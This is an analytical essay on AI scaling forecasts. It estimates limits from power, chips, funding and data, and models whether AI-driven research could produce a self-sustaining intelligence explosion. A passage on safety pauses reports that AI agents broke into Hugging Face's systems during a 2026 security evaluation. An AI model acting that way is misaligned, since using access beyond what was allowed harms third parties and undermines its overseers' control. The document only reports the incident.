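| Training compute grows 0.5 OOMs a year | Grok 4 was above the trend in 2025, with no larger run known since | On trend in 2025, unclear now |
| Algorithms add 0.5 OOMs a year | About 0.5 for pre-training and 1.0 with post-training, both uncertain | Plausible |
| Cluster of about 1 million H100 equivalents around 2026 | Largest data centre has 1.5 million | Met |
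| Tens of millions of H100 equivalents shipped in 2026 | About 35 million, if recent growth continued | Probably met |
| About $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | About $700 billion by a rough calculation | Probably exceeded |
| $100 billion of yearly AI revenue at one company by mid-2026 | About $40 billion, if recent growth continued | Probably missed |
| Models overtake experts on GPQA | Leading models score above experts | Met |
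| AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Deadline has not passed | Open |

The ECI gives a rough test of his total. If the best score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4's release until September 2024 and by 14 a year afterwards, it gained about 39 points by November 2026. That is 2.6 OOMs at 15 points per OOM, compared with the 3.7 OOMs his trend implied. The two estimates would agree if the slope were about 11 points per OOM, so the index can't be used to settle the question until someone measures the slope well.

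Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 could be wrong even if his count of the orders of magnitude (OOMs) is accurate. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then reasoned that another jump of the same size could produce an expert. That step is an analogy with human development, and he has no measurement of how much effective compute an AI would need to do an AI researcher's job.

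## Limits on the supply of compute, money and data

The baseline projection has training compute growing 5× a year. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so five more years at that rate would lead to a training run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That run would require enough electricity, chips, training data and money to pay for the power and hardware. Training compute can grow no faster than the scarcest of these allows.

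### The 2024 estimate for 2030

Most discussions start from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, when training compute was growing about 4× a year. The paper estimated how large a training run the supply of each input could support by 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

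The dates in this table extrapolate from Grok 4:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Reached at 5× a year | Reached at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2027–2029 | 2028–2031 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2027–2030 | 2028–2033 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2028–2031 | 2030–2033 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2028–2033 | 2029–2037 |
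| Delays inside the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2030–2033 | 2033–2036 |

The limits on power and chips are for 2030, when supplies should be larger than they are now, so any earlier date for those rows is probably too optimistic. Training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029 if they grow 5× a year, and around the end of 2030 if they grow 3× a year. So growth could slow considerably and still match the 2024 projection.

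Epoch AI mostly keeps the conclusion in its later work but is less sure of the pace. Its *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in compute, investment, data and energy can all continue to 2030. It lists the most likely causes of a departure from these trends as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of AI research.

Epoch AI's head of data, Yafah Edelman, said in the podcast *AI in 2040*, recorded in 2025, that growth in training compute had probably already fallen below 5× a year. Much of the past growth came from longer training runs, and she doubted that developers would go much beyond three to six months. Companies that start later get faster chips and better algorithms, and they don't want to wait half a year before they can begin turning a model into a product. Without longer runs, she estimated growth at 2.5× to 3×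 a year. Starting from Grok 4, that rate would lead to training runs of between 8 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Developers could sustain 5× growth for a couple of years by using entire clusters for training, but she didn't expect them to.

### Electric power

The 2024 power estimate scales up from Llama 3.1 405B. Its 16,000 H100s needed about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

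27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 gigawatts

The assumption about longer runs matters a lot here. If runs stayed as short as Llama's, the same computation would take about 17 gigawatts.

Later projections are similar. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI also projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. For comparison, the largest sites in late 2026 are approaching 1 gigawatt, and OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

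The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, but developers have difficulty getting the several gigawatts they need in one place. Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster of data centres, had nearly 300 in 2024, with a combined peak capacity of about 5 gigawatts. Building next to a power station avoids some of the cost and delay of a grid connection, but existing stations have sold much of their output under long contracts. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided the shared costs of the grid.

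A developer can also spread a run over several sites. Epoch AI estimated that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, and that 30 gigawatts of that would be available for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, the run could draw about 8 gigawatts. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and two more years of tripling would take it to 17 gigawatts, more than half of Epoch AI's 2030 estimate for all AI in the country. The estimate therefore looks cautious, unless recent growth can't last.

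Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of compute, so developers have a reason to pay whatever it takes to get it. Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a run to cost about 40% as much as its chips, and thought new gas or solar supply could be ready three to five years after a decision to build. It now reports that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. In 2025 its researchers expected Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready in late 2029 or 2030. As of November 2026, they expect it to hold 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. This evidence suggests that power constraints have so far delayed projects but not limited their size.

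### Chips and memory

To make an AI chip, the manufacturer mounts a processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy, and joins them in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and this memory as the immediate limits on production. It still estimated that a single training run could have about 100 million H100 equivalents by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

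If chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the cumulative total will rise from about 20 million at the end of 2025 to roughly 140 million by the end of 2027 and 360 million by the end of 2028. A developer with 10% to 40% of the world's chips would reach 100 million between 2028 and early 2030. Recent shipments are consistent with continued growth. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

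Memory has not obviously fallen behind either. The world's capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory, grew faster in the past year than its capacity for arithmetic. But customers want more inference than they can get, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Chips that serve these customers are unavailable for training.

Chip factories will be harder to expand than chip orders. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's earnings for 2025 alone could have paid for the last three years of investment by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of its chips. The industry evidently has the money, but substantially upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four or five.

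Even without a shortage, if training runs use a constant share of the world's chips and stop getting longer, their compute can grow only as fast as the total stock. That stock is now growing 3.3× a year, and its growth is likely to slow.

### Whether spending can outgrow the economy

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that AI developers may "run out of GDP". As Cunningham and colleagues describe the argument, productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI research.

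If the capacity sold grows 2.5× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× more each year, spending on chips has to grow about 1.7× a year. Starting from the $700 billion estimated earlier for 2026, it would pass $3 trillion in 2029, a tenth of the present US economy. By about 2034 it would exceed the entire US economy, even if the economy grew 4% a year. The starting figure is rough, but halving it delays these dates by less than 18 months. The build-out is already large enough to show up in national statistics. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* finds that the growth in AI investment by five technology companies since mid-2023 equals about 10% of the increase in US dollar GDP over two years.

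The counterargument is that AI enlarges the economy. More capable systems produce more output, some of that output pays for compute and data, and these make the next systems more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models. A budget that looks impossible today might be a modest share of GDP in an economy full of AI workers.

I find the reply sound in principle, but so far the evidence for it is thin.

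AI companies' revenue has grown about 3× a year, faster than the 1.7× that chip spending requires, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still finance most of these companies' spending. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. Chatbot users seem to get far more value than they pay for, but AI companies can't use that surplus to buy chips.

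The consultancy Bain estimated that AI would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to fund the computing power for expected demand, and that revenue would fall $800 billion short (Fortune, 2025). The podcast *AI in 2040* puts AI companies' 2025 revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. If it was between $20 billion and $50 billion, it would have to grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 a year to reach $2 trillion in five years. That is slower than recent growth but faster than the yearly doubling that the podcast treats as plausible, so modest differences in expected growth determine whether there is enough money.

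*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that funding can't sustain the pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise says that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough with scale to justify the expense.

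### Longer waits between investments

Money could run short before any of these totals do, because investors want to see returns before they commit more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will scale up in steps of perhaps 10×, and that each step takes longer than the last:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
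| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in a company's total compute adds roughly a year of delay. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates around 2035 once the delays are included. Training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if they took a larger share of the company's compute.

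The slowdown has not appeared yet. A year after the essay, compute spending was still growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic. However, a year is a short time to test an argument about factories that take five years to build, and the essay says the effect might be only half as large. Companies can also shorten lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually took one to two years.

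### Training data

Developers who follow Hoffmann and colleagues' advice increase parameters and data together, so training compute grows with the square of the data. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens, the model then has D / 20 parameters, and the formula for training compute becomes:

6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, some 50 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the total. After allowing for poor quality and repeated use of the same text, Epoch AI estimated the supply at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Compute grows with roughly the square of the data, so this 50-fold range in data means a more than 3,000-fold range in compute,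 by far the widest of the five limits.

*Slowdown After 2028* is at the pessimistic end of the forecasts and predicts that natural text will run out around 2029. It also expresses doubt that reinforcement learning can fill the gap, since current methods might mostly bring out abilities acquired in pre-training. But the ECI has risen faster since reasoning models appeared, which suggests that reinforcement learning is very valuable.

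Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between two sources of better data. Filtering web text looks like a one-off gain, but developers can commission more material for post-training, and AI systems could help design it. Data may then become another cost that grows with the budget, though this is hard to check because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on data.

### Delays inside very large runs

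A training run consists of many steps in sequence. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, the software calculates corrections to the model, and the chips exchange results before the next step can begin. Adding chips reduces the time spent on arithmetic but not the time signals take to travel between chips.

Developers can shorten a training run by processing more text in each step, known as a larger batch, so that the run needs fewer steps. But beyond the critical batch size, larger batches teach the model little more. Larger models also need more steps, and each step takes longer because the data passes through more layers. A run that has to finish within a given time therefore has a maximum size, which Epoch AI estimated at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP with 2024 hardware.

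A later Epoch AI paper places this wall near 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. It also finds that efficiency starts to fall much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where moving data begins to take longer than the arithmetic. This lower threshold is 40 times Grok 4's compute, and growth of 5× a year would reach it in late 2027. Utilisation would then fall, so training compute would grow more slowly than the number of chips. Faster connections or better ways of using large batches would raise both thresholds.

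### Local opposition and safety pauses

Residents and governments can also slow the construction of data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The three-year total is about an eighth of the estimated spending on chips in 2026 alone, and some of the projects may go ahead elsewhere. The opposition would matter more if it spread to the few places that can supply a gigawatt of power quickly.

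OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some training in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, says the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

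At the baseline rate of 1.18 OOMs a year, a two-week pause reduces growth by about 0.05 OOMs and a six-month pause by about 0.6. These figures probably overstate the lasting loss, because data centre construction continues during a pause and the next run can be larger. Research missed during the pause is harder to make up.

### How much slower growth would delay progress

The earlier example took 4.3 years to gain five OOMs, with hardware growing 5× a year and software 3×. If hardware grew only 2×, the total would be 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 OOMs a year, and the same gain would take 6.4 years. If software progress slows along with experiment compute, as in the research model described earlier, the wait is much longer:

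| Hardware growth per year | Years to gain five OOMs, software stays at 3× | Years, software slows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3.3× | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 2.5× | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 2× | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 1.25× | 8.7 | 31 |

In the last column, software growth stays at 0.68 times hardware growth, measured in OOMs, as in the baseline. The bottom row uses the growth rate that Europe 2031 projects for the world's total compute in 2031.

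Whitfill and colleagues extend that research model to METR's time horizon. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, then, with growth in OOMs:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Everything before the last term is a constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months would then double every fourteen. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 4.3 years at the old pace and 8.6 years at the new one.

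The formula works only if 0.454, the effect of extra training compute, stays the same across algorithms and scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama and Qwen models they had used to estimate the figure. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. Correcting for the fixed amount of training text in the Llama family raised this to 95%. The line holds reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it flattens somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the test decisive.

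The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. Spending grows at its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

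If the flattening is real, one-week tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference, since halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The most important assumption is that compute limits research more than labour does, which excludes a software intelligence explosion from the model. The projected dates also depend on the trend from 2019 to 2025, and would be earlier if horizons have grown faster since then.

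## Modelling AI systems that improve AI

The projections so far assume that research continues at about its recent pace. But developers already use their own models for part of that research, so a better model could speed up work on the next one. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how much more research a better model makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

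### What Good's argument leaves out

The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at all intellectual work. Because that work includes designing machines, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The conclusion requires a further assumption about how hard the improvements are to find. Suppose a machine takes one year to design a successor that is 10% better. The easy improvements are now gone, so the successor needs two years to find the next 10%. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but progress slows. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an explosion.

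Good's idea is now usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use that term for different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, some mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean research that needs no people. A METR research note says these definitions have caused a lot of confusion. It instead asks whether there would be a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips.

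### The research equation

Most attempts to answer that question use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, as before, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The left side is the speed at which A increases, in units that make any constant equal to 1. Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation with experiment compute in place of R. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

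growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because people duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both are 1, a developer has to double its research effort every time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. As in the earlier projections, if research effort grows steadily, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as research effort, measured in OOMs. With λ = 1, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so if r is 2, software becomes four times as efficient.

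As long as people do the research and β is positive, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers, or an equivalent number of better ones. R is then proportional to A, so in suitable units:

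growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. At exactly 1, software efficiency keeps doubling at a constant pace.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of three months, the model gives:

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
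|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 6, 12, 24 | 256 years |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 | 10 months |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. If the first takes 3 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 3 / (1 − 0.71), or about 10 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

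No real system could follow that path to the end. The twentieth doubling would take three hours, which is too short to train and test a large model, and there must be some limit to how efficient software can get. Long before then, progress would probably slow, either because r fell as the best ideas ran out or because research had to wait for experiments on a fixed number of chips. The equation is more useful for judging whether progress would speed up at first than for predicting when it would stop.

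While r determines whether growth speeds up, λ affects how sharply. With r = 2 but λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 19 months instead of 10.

Automation could also make progress much faster for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose it multiplies research effort by 100, with λ = 1 and r = 0.5. Software would at first improve 100 times as fast as before. This speedup would shrink as ideas got harder to find and disappear once efficiency had risen 100-fold. A period of very fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

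The model also uses one number, A, for two kinds of efficiency. It defines A by the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run each one. Cunningham and colleagues treat the two separately in an appendix. Better training methods produce more capable researchers, better inference methods produce more of them, and all of these researchers can work on improving either kind of method. The two feedback loops add together, so they could jointly cross the threshold even if better training methods alone would not.

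### How researchers estimate r

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this shortcut with statistical methods that allow for random variation and for growth that hasn't settled down:

| Field | r from the shortcut | r from the statistical method | 90% range |
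|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.2–0.3 |

Linear programming finds the best use of limited resources, and SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The ranges for chess and the US economy are approximate conversions of the published standard errors.

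Chess has the best data of the software fields. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. But the shortcut assumes that growth in research effort can sustain the current growth in efficiency. With r at 0.83, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could have in the long run. The shortcut's estimate of r was therefore about three times too high, which put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

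For each of the other four software fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall growth rate for efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. This was too little data to check whether the equation fits, and they call the results tentative. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has especially weak support. The study behind it says that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues turned this into a two-year doubling time by assuming that hardware had followed Moore's law.

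λ and β are also hard to estimate separately from US economic data, because productivity and the number of researchers rose together so steadily that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The same problem arises for AI, where research inputs and software efficiency have both grown roughly exponentially.

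None of these estimates is for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives them the most weight. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems improving AI software on roughly fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson start from two estimates of how long efficiency takes to double. The estimate for training, eight months, is probably too long because it omits post-training. The estimate for running models, about four months, is probably too short because it is based on prices, which also fall when hardware gets cheaper or profit margins shrink. They settle on six months for both, or 4× a year.

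Eth and Davidson compare software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and conclude that software has probably grown faster, so r is probably above 1. The staff of leading AI companies has grown 2× to 3× a year, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. With software progress at 4× a year, this comparison gives an r between 1.3 and 2.0. But researchers also had more compute for experiments every year, and counting only people credits them with discoveries that also required that compute. If total research inputs grew 5× a year, r would be only 0.86.

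In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho notes that several estimates of r assume software progress of 3× a year, whereas his central estimate is 10×. By the shortcut, his figure alone would roughly double the estimated r. But he adds that these estimates attribute all software progress to research, and they are too high if much of it came from using the same few methods at larger scale. He isn't sure which correction is larger.

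### Davidson's model of partial automation

In the equation above, AI systems take over all the research at once. In practice, they are likely to take it over gradually, and progress could speed up well before AGI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models this period of partial automation.

The share of research tasks that AI can do limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose research consists of many equally large tasks, and AI does half of them at negligible cost. The human researchers can then move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people and research could go up to twice as fast. If AI does 80% of the tasks, the limit is 5×, and at 90% it is 10×. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit the most. Research is unlikely to reach these limits if it also depends on experiments.

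In the model, developers spend more on chips, and research improves both chips and software. Effective compute therefore grows, and AI can do more tasks, including some of this research. Forethought describes the model as covering every input to AI progress, including hardware research and spending on compute, whereas Forethought's later work looks more closely at software alone.

At the baseline rate of 1.18 OOMs a year, it would take 3.4 years to cross Davidson's gap of four OOMs between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI. If automation doubled the average growth rate over the period, it would take 1.7 years. Both inputs are very uncertain, particularly the four OOMs, which nobody can measure before AGI exists.

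### Feedback through chips and the economy

Models that hold hardware fixed leave out some of the strongest feedback. AI systems could help design better chips, and they could make the economy more productive, which would pay for more chips. Including these effects lowers the threshold that software has to reach.

Erdil and colleagues work through a simple case. Output depends on technology and on capital raised to the power α. The economy reinvests part of its output in capital, and research effort grows in proportion to capital. Growth then becomes explosive if:

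r + α > 1

α is usually put at about a third. With an r of 0.25, as they estimate for the US economy, the sum is 0.58, so growth would slow down if nothing else changed. But if machines could replace workers, output would depend almost entirely on capital and α would approach 1. A very small r would then be enough.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several kinds of research that help each other. Suppose making software 1% better increases the yearly improvement in software by only 0.8%, which is not quite enough for software research to sustain its own acceleration. Suppose the same holds for hardware, but a 1% improvement in either one also increases the yearly improvement in the other by 0.3%. If both get 1% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%. The yearly improvements then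 grow faster than the technologies themselves, so the growth rate rises.

In their model, growth becomes explosive if these links between kinds of research, together with the money from higher output, outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite output in the model, within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. That condition is demanding because it requires automating many kinds of physical and scientific work quickly.

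Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough, subjective odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The order makes sense because building more chips doesn't require many new discoveries, whereas better software depends entirely on them.

The feedback loops most likely to sustain growth are also the slowest. A developer can adopt a better algorithm in its next experiment, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Software progress would therefore probably accelerate first, and continued growth would then depend on hardware and the wider economy.

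A smaller version of the economic loop is already running inside AI companies. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can speed up progress without a noticeable effect on GDP. But they leave it out of their numerical estimate, partly because the larger economic loops would take longer.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

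People still do much of AI research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't yet double research effort. If making software 1% more efficient raises research effort by p%, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes r × p > 1. The earlier threshold of r = 1 is the case where p = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use this condition to test whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They split p into two steps, because more efficient software first has to produce a more capable model, which then has to make research more productive. The result has three elasticities, which measure how much one quantity responds to another in percentage terms:

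| Elasticity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1 | Software efficiency and research inputs both grow about 3× a year |
| Research effort gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Unknown | No direct measurements |
| ECI points gained per natural-log unit of software efficiency | 6.5 | How the ECI rises with training compute |

The last value assumes that better software improves a model as much as an equal factor of extra compute. The middle one is unknown, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

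1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. In terms of the earlier model, doubling software efficiency adds 6.5 × ln(2) = 4.5 points, which at this rate doubles research effort.

To estimate the actual gain, they look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, so they assume no benefit at the start. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4×, meaning that they believed AI had multiplied their output by four. The gain per point is then:

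ln(4) / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a factor of about 1.5, less than the 2 needed for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this is probably not happening yet, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

The 9% could easily be too high. It relies on people's own estimates of their productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think 4× is very likely an overestimate. A 2× uplift would give only 4% per point. Engineers' work is also just one input to research, so making them four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much progress. And the survey comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

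Another method used by Cunningham and colleagues also suggests a lower figure. They estimate that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the overall benefit to research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Reaching the 15% threshold would require that share to be at least half. Even the 9% figure would require 29% to 58%, and they think the actual share is probably still low. But the 15% to 30% range combines two older studies of different tasks and models, so it is weak evidence too.

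However, an average since early 2025 could hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had no effect and the last eight produced the whole 4×, the recent gain would be ln(4) / 8 = 0.17 per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### How much the threshold could move

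The 15% threshold also depends on the two growth rates used to calculate r. If software efficiency grows 10× a year, as Ho estimates, while research inputs still grow 3×, r rises to ln(10) / ln(3) = 2.1. The threshold then falls to 1 / (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%. The observed 9% is above that, which would suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

The following table applies the formula to other growth rates. Only the 15% comes from Cunningham and colleagues; the other thresholds are new calculations.

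| Software growth per year | Research inputs grow 2× | Research inputs grow 3× | Research inputs grow 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 26% | 42% | 61% |
| 3× | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 6× | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| 10× | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Using Ho and colleagues' central estimate that software grows 6× a year, and assuming inputs grow 3× a year, the threshold is almost exactly the observed figure. Ordinary disagreements about the growth rates are therefore enough to reverse the conclusion.

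Changing only the software rate is a little misleading, though, because the slope of 6.5 has to fit the same data. If software grew 10× a year and training compute 5×, effective compute would grow 50×. At 6.5 points per natural-log unit, the ECI would rise by 25 points a year, but the best score has risen by only 14. A slope of 3.6 would fit that rise and move the threshold from 7% back up to 13%.

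However, the training compute of the best models may have grown much more slowly than 5× a year. If it grew only 1.5× a year, the slope would be 5.2 and the threshold about 9%. So the 7% figure is probably too low, but the true threshold could still be close to the observed gain.

The software rate has wide error bars and is doubtful for other reasons too. The 3× figure covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023, while the figures for research inputs come mostly from later years. Neither 3× nor Ho's 10× necessarily applies to fixed hardware, where software could no longer benefit from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite 1.5× a year for progress at small scale. If that rate applies to a fixed stock of chips, the threshold is 42%, far above anything observed.

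Research inputs are no easier to measure. Their total growth should be a spending-weighted average of the growth in human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Companies don't publish the weights or most of the growth rates. Staff numbers include many people who don't do research, and the 3× figure for experiment compute comes from the growth of the world's AI chips.

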